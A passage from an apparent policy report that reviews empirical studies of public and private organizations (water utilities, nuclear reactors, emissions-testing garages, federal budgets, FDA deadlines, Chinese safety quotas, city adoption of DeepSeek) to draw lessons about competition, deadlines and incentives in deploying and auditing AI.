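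Fu and colleagues found signs of this in the regulators' notes, which describe many private systems that missed a required sample and never submitted it. Skipping the test can also save money, because a contaminant violation may force the owner to hire engineers or replace pipes, while a missed sample may lead only to an order to submit it. Fu and colleagues therefore do not conclude that public water is less safe.

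Neither explanation fully accounts for the opposite results on water quality. Location may matter, because Fu and colleagues found smaller gaps when they compared systems in the same municipality instead of the same state. A companion analysis to *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?* avoided some of this problem by following systems that changed owners. It found that compliance fell after privatization and rose after a public takeover, though the rise was small and only marginally significant.

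The water studies therefore don't support a general rule that either public or private monopolies are more careful. They also show that an organization can have fewer recorded violations because it doesn't look for them. A count of known AI failures would have the same problem, since an agency or company that never tests a model for bias has no biased results to report.

### Punishing public and private polluters

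The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarizes a study by Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson of 728 private and 1,787 government facilities in six states that discharged wastewater under the Clean Water Act between 1997 and 2016. Government facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took action against them, but the study found no significant effect at private facilities. The results for government facilities contradict the theory of political costs, which suggests that penalties have little effect on public managers.

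Compliance also varied by type of public facility. City sewage plants broke discharge limits more often than private facilities but were more diligent about reporting. Other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, broke the limits less often than private ones. A sewage plant has to accept whatever comes down the pipes, so its violations may be weak evidence of how carefully its managers work.

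Regulators took action against city sewage plants more often than against private facilities, but the sewage plants also committed more violations. Regulators may not have treated them more harshly for each violation, so the more frequent action may not contradict Konisky and Teodoro's finding of lighter penalties.

Davies and Probst report in *Regulating Government* that public bodies accounted for two-thirds of the major facilities in significant noncompliance with the Clean Water Act. That share is weaker evidence of poor public compliance than it seems, because governments owned 71% of the facilities in Earnhart and Jacobson's sample. Davies and Probst also describe the Department of Energy's nuclear sites as the worst hazardous waste problem in the country. Many of those sites made material for nuclear weapons during the arms race, in which the rival was the Soviet Union rather than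 a company.

The deterrence study is a reason not to assume that public agencies will ignore an AI regulator. OMB's rules on high-impact AI have no penalties, so federal agencies' uneven compliance with them is not evidence of how they would respond to real enforcement.

### Nuclear reactors in competitive markets

The sale of American nuclear reactors is closer to a test of how competition affects safety. Until the late 1990s, utilities ran the reactors and state regulators set electricity prices to cover the utilities' costs. When many states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that had to compete on wholesale prices. Most of the sellers were also private companies, so the sales changed the reactors' exposure to competition more than their form of ownership.

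Some policymakers feared that the new owners of reactors sold by utilities would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety over the same period at the reactors that utilities sold and those they kept. This comparison removes the effect of nationwide trends, such as better technology.

At the reactors sold, she found fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction). Workers' exposure to radiation also fell. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that output at the same reactors rose by about 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The new owners therefore ran the reactors harder without an apparent loss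 of safety.

Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe reactor loses its owner money. At an example price of $40 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $960,000 a day from selling power. In a 30-day shutdown it would lose almost $29 million in sales, while most of its costs would continue. A utility whose prices covered its costs had less to lose from a shutdown, so it had a weaker reason to prevent the faults that cause one.

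Later work weakens the claim that competition made reactors safer. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrects several problems with the data and methods in earlier research and finds a much smaller effect on initiating events. The effect is not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 are excluded. This leaves little evidence that competition reduced these events, but it doesn't show that competition made reactors more dangerous.

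The sales changed the size of nuclear companies as well as the competition they faced. Before the sales, most companies owned only one or two reactors, while the buyers built up larger fleets. A company with many reactors can spread the cost of specialists and apply what it learns at one plant to the others. Any improvement in safety could have come from this experience. Hospitals in chains are similarly more likely to check their AI models.

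Hausman adds that her explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. Without that threat, an owner might keep a faulty reactor running to avoid losing sales. Inspectors' experience matters too. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) found in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that plants far from a regulator's regional office tended to get less experienced inspectors. Doubling inspectors' experience raised the plant staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points.

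The prospect of lost sales also gives owners too little reason to prevent the worst accidents, because the law limits what they must pay after a nuclear disaster and the public would bear much of the loss. Hausman could measure only smaller events, which presumably become more common as the risk of disaster rises. An owner about to close a plant has less future income to protect and might skip repairs.

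### Garages that compete to pass cars

New York State licenses private garages, dealers and gas stations to test vehicle emissions. Drivers want to pass and can choose their garage, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in that choice. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines whether competition made the garages more lenient, using all 28 million computerized tests at the state's 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010.

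The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price. Repair work was worth more to them than the tests. Servicing one popular car cost over $2,200 a year, about half of which was gross profit for the garage. Drivers who failed were 11% less likely to return for their next test.

Bennett and colleagues found that garages with more rivals within 0.2 miles had higher pass rates, after adjusting for each car's model, age, mileage and location. Each additional rival led a garage to pass roughly one more of every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times that effect, and pass rates continued to rise until a garage had about six rivals.

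A higher pass rate could have an innocent explanation, such as better repairs in busy areas, but several further comparisons suggest cheating:

- Older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, which also resets the indicators that show whether the car has finished checking itself. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two indicators unset, but newer cars could have only one. Rivals raised the pass rate for the older group and had almost no effect on the newer one.
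- New garages, which had few regular customers, responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did.
- Rivals had no significant effect on the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.
- Rivals did not raise pass rates at the 442 facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars or a utility's vans.

The results from these fleet facilities are some of the most direct evidence for the assumption that organizations without competition are more careful. With no other facilities nearby, they had a pass rate 4.3 percentage points lower than garages open to the public, after the same adjustments. However, a police car may be in worse condition than a private car of the same age and mileage, so stricter testing may not explain the whole gap.

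The effect of each rival is small, partly because of how Bennett and colleagues measured competition. A garage with no rival within 0.2 miles could still lose a driver to a garage half a mile away, so few garages in the study were true monopolies. The cheating also continued even though the state audited garages regularly. In 2010 it audited every facility at least once, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109.

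Carmakers show a similar pattern. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition between carmakers to more cheating on emissions. But cooperation between carmakers can also increase pollution. Three German carmakers agreed to limit the size of the tanks that hold the fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust. Smaller tanks left more trunk space, which buyers wanted, but the cars used less fluid and polluted more. Because of the agreement, no company had to fear that a rival would advertise a cleaner car with a bigger tank.

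Competition does not always encourage misconduct, even when customers might welcome it. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that a market with many small companies can resist misconduct if the companies respond to new rivals by specializing, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. A mechanic may feel little guilt about passing a car that pollutes too much, though, because doing so harms nobody in particular.

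### What carries over to AI

Competition affected reactors and garages differently because a reactor that breaks down loses sales to other power plants, while a garage that tests honestly loses customers to other garages. Poor safety harms outsiders in both industries, but only the reactor's owner also loses money when something goes wrong.

Competition can make AI companies more cautious or less. A business whose AI service keeps failing will lose customers, so competition gives it a reason to test for reliability. But competition could have the opposite effect if customers want something that harms other people. Someone who wants help writing a convincing scam will prefer the model that refuses least, just as the owner of a polluting car prefers a garage that is lenient on emissions tests.

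The garages are an especially close parallel to companies that audit AI. New York City's hiring law and the White House accord both rely on outside auditors. If a developer can choose its auditor and replace one that gives it a bad report, auditors will compete for its business and may become more lenient, even if the developer has no rivals. Some states avoid this problem in vehicle testing by running the test stations themselves, so the inspectors have no repair business to win. A regulator could similarly choose each AI developer's auditor and pay the auditor from a common fund.

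The results on reactors are harder to apply to AI because nuclear inspectors know what a dangerous fault looks like and can shut a plant down. Robotaxi companies face a comparable threat of being shut down, but few other AI companies do. A company selling software that ranks job applicants can keep earning money from it for years without anyone noticing a fault.

The political difficulty of complying applies more directly to public agencies. A manager who wants to hire people to test an AI system may have to request the money in a budget that already assumes the system will produce savings. A separate budget for testing could remove that obstacle, but competition would not.

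## Measured effects of budget cycles, deadlines and promotion incentives

Budgets can push public managers to hurry as well as to save money. US federal agencies lose most of their unspent funds when the fiscal year ends on September 30, so they have a reason to spend them before then. Official deadlines and promotion rules can also reward speed in organizations without competitors. Researchers have measured the effects of all three pressures, though mostly outside AI.

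### Money that expires in September

In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) attribute the year-end spending rush to sensible planning. An agency can't predict what it will need, so it keeps a reserve for most of the year. If no emergency comes, it has to spend the reserve in the last few weeks or return it to the Treasury.

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency has $2 million left in late September, and the only project ready to start is an AI tool that costs $2 million and would be worth $1.2 million to the public. Buying the tool wastes $800,000. But the agency can't save the money for a better project, so it compares the tool with getting nothing. It may also fear that Congress will treat unspent money as a sign that the agency needs less next year.

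Liebman and Mahoney examined 14.6 million federal purchases from 2004 to 2009. Agencies did 8.7% of their spending in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the average for other weeks. A former procurement officer on the West Coast said he got a call at 9 p.m. every September 30, when the fiscal year had just ended in the East, asking whether he could use some money in the three hours he had left.

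*Use it or lose it* (American Economic Association, 2017) tested whether the year-end spending rush affected quality, using government ratings of 686 large information technology projects worth $130 billion. The ratings combine each project's cost and schedule with a judgment by the agency's chief information officer. The odds of a lower rating were at least 2.3 times as high for projects that began in the last week of the year as for other projects.

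A few expensive failures account for much of the gap in ratings between projects funded in the last week of the year and the rest. In a 2013 draft, Liebman and Mahoney reported that projects rated below 4 out of 10 received 49% of the money committed in that week, compared with 9% of the money committed during the rest of the year. By number of projects, the shares were 10.6% and 5.7%.

The draft also tests whether the gap arises because disorganized staff leave their bad projects until September. The gap was about as large between projects from the same purchasing office, so differences in staff probably don't explain it. The share of spending on contracts that attracted only one bid, normally 20%, also rose by 1.7 percentage points in the last week, which is a sign of haste. But Liebman and Mahoney could not tell how much of the drop in quality came from rushing, which would be evidence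 of carelessness, and how much came from agencies leaving their least important projects until last, which would not.

The Department of Justice is a useful comparison because it can carry over some unspent money for information technology, but not for most other purchases.

| Share of spending in the last week of the year | Information technology | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
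| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

At other agencies, the share of spending that fell in the last week of the year was 3.6 percentage points higher for technology than for everything else, while at the Justice Department it was 5.9 points lower. This 9.5-point difference is good evidence that expiring money causes the year-end rush. The evidence on quality is much weaker. The American Economic Association credits Justice with maintaining the quality of its projects at the end of the year, but only one of the department's 15 rated projects began in the last week, and it had the department's highest rating.

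A later study casts doubt on the drop in quality. Fichtner and Albanese (2018), in *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste*, examined 208 technology projects from 2014 to 2017. Chief information officers rated projects that began in the last month of the fiscal year slightly higher than the rest, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.9. Starting in the last month also had almost no relationship with running late or over budget. Unlike Liebman and Mahoney, Fichtner and Albanese did not adjust for differences between agencies or kinds of project. They warn that the ratings may be unreliable, since government auditors had found that officials underestimated the risk of 19 out of 25 defense programs.

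The evidence that agencies rush to spend is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the rush affects quality. None of this research measured whether agencies tested what they bought. A hurried AI contract might leave out the agency's right to examine the model, and a project rating might not reveal the omission.

Companies also face year-end pressure. Liebman and Mahoney cite research by Paul Oyer, who found that sales rise at the end of companies' fiscal years because of how companies pay salespeople and executives. This pressure would remain even if a company had no competitors. It differs from the budget pressure behind Robodebt, where officials had to deliver savings they had promised.

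### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States, and it has no competitors because no one else can grant that approval. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA fees, and in return it agrees to speed targets. In 2008 the target was to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the agency to meet these deadlines. But the companies' fees paid for about half of its $680 million budget for reviewing new drugs, which gave it a strong reason to try.

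*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. It counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if the drug later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most severe kind on a drug label.

The FDA pointed out mistakes in the study's data. Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. He published his raw data and corrected the results (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*).

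| Drugs with serious safety problems | Original study | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Approved just before a deadline | 14% | 15% of 88 drugs |
| Approved at other times | 3% | 5% of 226 drugs |

The correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from almost five to three. About 13 of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious problems, compared with about four expected at the lower rate. The finding therefore depends on a difference of about nine drugs, and a few disputed warnings could change it noticeably.

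The rush may not have caused all of the extra problems. A drug that raises difficult questions takes longer to review, so it is more likely to still be under review when the deadline approaches. It may also be more dangerous, however carefully the FDA reviews it. Later researchers have disagreed about how robust the finding is.

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked for a similar effect where there was no official deadline. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6% of their drug approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. American approvals peaked before Thanksgiving but not before Lunar New Year, and the pattern was reversed in Asia.

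Cohen and colleagues think approvals surge in December because regulators want to clear their desks before a break. Official targets are an unlikely explanation, because they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. The FDA's reporting year is also an unlikely explanation, because it ends in September. Companies could have caused the surge by applying ten months earlier, but US applications did not rise in February.

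Drugs approved in these busy periods had significantly more reports of harm, including hospitalizations and deaths, after adjustment for the disease they treated and other characteristics. Drugs approved in December had even more when the regulator had approved few drugs earlier that year. These reports are an imperfect measure, since a popular drug will have more of them because more people take it. Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year.

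A rushed regulator could reject drugs instead of approving them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that approvals are more attractive because people notice them immediately and compare regulators by how many drugs they approve, while side effects may take years to appear. The theory of multiple tasks describes this imbalance between measured and unmeasured work.

### The cost of a slow regulator

According to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, the FDA's median review time was 26.6 months before a 1992 law introduced fees for drug companies, and 9.9 months after another law in 2012. The fees paid for more reviewers, so faster reviews were not necessarily less careful.

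A long review can be just as harmful as a short one if patients die waiting for a drug that works. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster approval under the 1992 law and its 1997 renewal saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than 56,000 years. That limit covers only drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, so it could miss harm from drugs that stayed on sale. Even so, the comparison suggests that the FDA had been too slow before 1992.

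Cohen and colleagues accept that rushing reviews could help patients if regulators are normally too strict. But they point out that a regulator whose standards are too high should lower them for every drug, not only for those it finishes reviewing in December.

The FDA had no competitors before or after the 1992 law, but its speed changed greatly after its funding and targets changed. Before the law, officials had more to fear from approving a harmful drug, whose victims could be identified, than from delaying a useful one. Blame-avoidance theory predicts slow decisions in that situation. The fees and deadlines then gave the agency a reason to avoid delay. A public body that approves or deploys AI could move too slowly or too quickly, depending on whether its funders and critics care more about harm or about delay.

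### Promotions that depended on accident figures

In 2004 China began setting yearly limits on accidental deaths for each province. Exceeding a limit could damage officials' chances of promotion. Some provinces (20, according to the economics blog Econlife, 2015) extended the incentive to city officials under a rule known as "no safety, no promotion".

Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the number of accidental deaths each province reported with that province's limit. Officials in a province with a limit of 400 deaths can make accidents less likely, but they can't control whether the final number is 399 or 401. If provinces reported honestly, totals just above the limit should be about as common as totals just below it. Fisman and Wang instead found a sharp break at the limit for every category of accident, which suggests that officials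 manipulated the figures.

The incentive may also have saved lives. Reported accidental deaths fell further in provinces that extended safety incentives to city officials. But officials had the same incentive to manipulate these figures, so it is hard to know how much of the fall was real. Provinces chose whether to adopt the rule, and those that did may already have been more serious about safety.

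Fisman and Wang found no sign that officials also exaggerated their death counts when they were comfortably below the limit. Officials had a reason to do this, because a province with few deaths could expect a stricter limit the next year.

These officials had a career reason to be careful, so the study shows that career incentives don't always favor speed. It also shows the danger of rewarding officials for safety records they compile themselves. If an agency promotes managers with few recorded AI errors, managers might improve their systems or stop recording complaints. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised anyone designing such incentives to imagine being the safety inspector and to expect both responses.

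### Chinese cities adopt DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free AI model that rivaled the best American ones. Within about a month, cities from Hohhot in the north to Guangzhou in the south were adding DeepSeek's models to government computer systems, according to Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China’s Cities Roll Out ‘AI Public Servants’*. *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (Jiang, Li and Yuan, 2025), in the state newspaper China Daily, described local governments as "racing" to adopt AI and similar technologies. *China embraces DeepSeek in public administration* (Torriti, 2025) also described cities and officials as competing to use the model.

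Local officials in China compete for promotion, and adopting a celebrated Chinese AI model was a quick way to look modern and loyal. This was not a market race, since city governments do not lose residents or revenue to one another because of the chatbot they use. In Zhengzhou, the city's Communist Party chief told senior officials to "deeply study and master" models such as DeepSeek and use them in making decisions, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025).

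Instructions from above are another likely explanation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that China's leaders encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster in critical infrastructure. But Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* found that local agencies were leading, while the central government had not announced whether it would itself use DeepSeek. DeepSeek was also free and possibly useful, so many cities might have adopted it quickly even if their officials had no interest in promotion.

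Studies of promotions in China differ on whether economic growth helps officials advance. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted when their economies grew faster. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) found no evidence that growth helped officials rise in the Communist Party's central leadership, where connections mattered more. Neither study is about adopting technology, and showing that adopting DeepSeek helped anyone get promoted would require data on individual officials' careers.

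It is also unclear how careless the rush was. A month is a short time to test a model on a city's own work, but the risk depends on the task. CSET, the Georgetown research center, translated the city of Xiamen's list of more than 100 possible uses of AI. Most were fairly harmless, such as finding mistakes in paperwork or helping teachers grade assignments, but several involved surveillance. The city used the list to invite proposals, so it does not show which systems were in use. The adoption of DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that governments can hurry without market competition, but weak evidence that they deployed AI carelessly.

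### How closely each pressure resembles a market race

The evidence is generally stronger for effects on timing than for effects on safety.

| Pressure | Evidence that it changes timing | Evidence that it affects quality or safety | Whether organizations or officials gain by beating others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring budgets | Strong, including the comparison with Justice | Mixed, and based on disputed ratings | No |
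| Deadlines | Strong, in several countries | Moderate, but hard to separate from differences between drugs | Only slightly, when people compare regulators' output |
| Promotion incentives | Suggestive, from the rush to adopt DeepSeek | Good evidence of manipulated records, with some sign of fewer deaths | Yes, when officials compete for the same jobs |

Expiring budgets are the least like a market race. If one agency delays a purchase until it has tested the product, no other agency gains an advantage, and the first agency loses only its own money. Promotion incentives are the most like a race. If promotions go to the fastest adopters, an official who waits may lose one to an official who doesn't, so each has to consider how fast the others are moving, as a company does with its competitors.

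The difference matters for choosing a remedy. Slowing a market race may take an agreement or a regulator, but Congress can ease the budget pressure on one agency without involving others, as it did for the Justice Department. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, giving agencies two extra months to spend their money would achieve 66% of the benefit of letting them keep it indefinitely. A government can also move an AI launch deadline. But one city would find it hard to opt out of a national promotion contest, since its officials would still be competing with those elsewhere.

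### Whether public managers take fewer risks

Public bodies could still be more cautious on average if they attract cautious people. Margaretha Buurman, Josse Delfgaauw and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Public Sector Employees: Risk Averse and Altruistic?* by offering respondents to a large survey a real choice between a gift certificate, a lottery ticket and a donation to charity. Public employees were less likely than private ones to choose the lottery ticket.

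Barry Bozeman and Gordon Kingsley (1998), in *Risk Culture in Public and Private Organizations*, asked managers about their organizations rather than themselves. They found little support for the common belief that public organizations are more averse to risk than private ones. How an organization worked mattered more. Managers reported less willingness to take risks where there was more red tape, where promotion had little to do with performance, and where elected officials were more involved.

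The two results are compatible because cautious employees can work for an organization that takes risks. As Robodebt showed, involving elected officials does not always make an organization careful, even if it makes managers feel less free to take risks themselves.

Neither study measured caution in deploying AI. People who choose a gift certificate over a lottery ticket protect themselves, while officials who launch an untested benefits system put other people at risk. An official who dislikes risk may still launch the system because missing the minister's deadline seems more dangerous. General attitudes to risk can predict such choices poorly, as they did in Fernández Domingos and Han's racing experiment.
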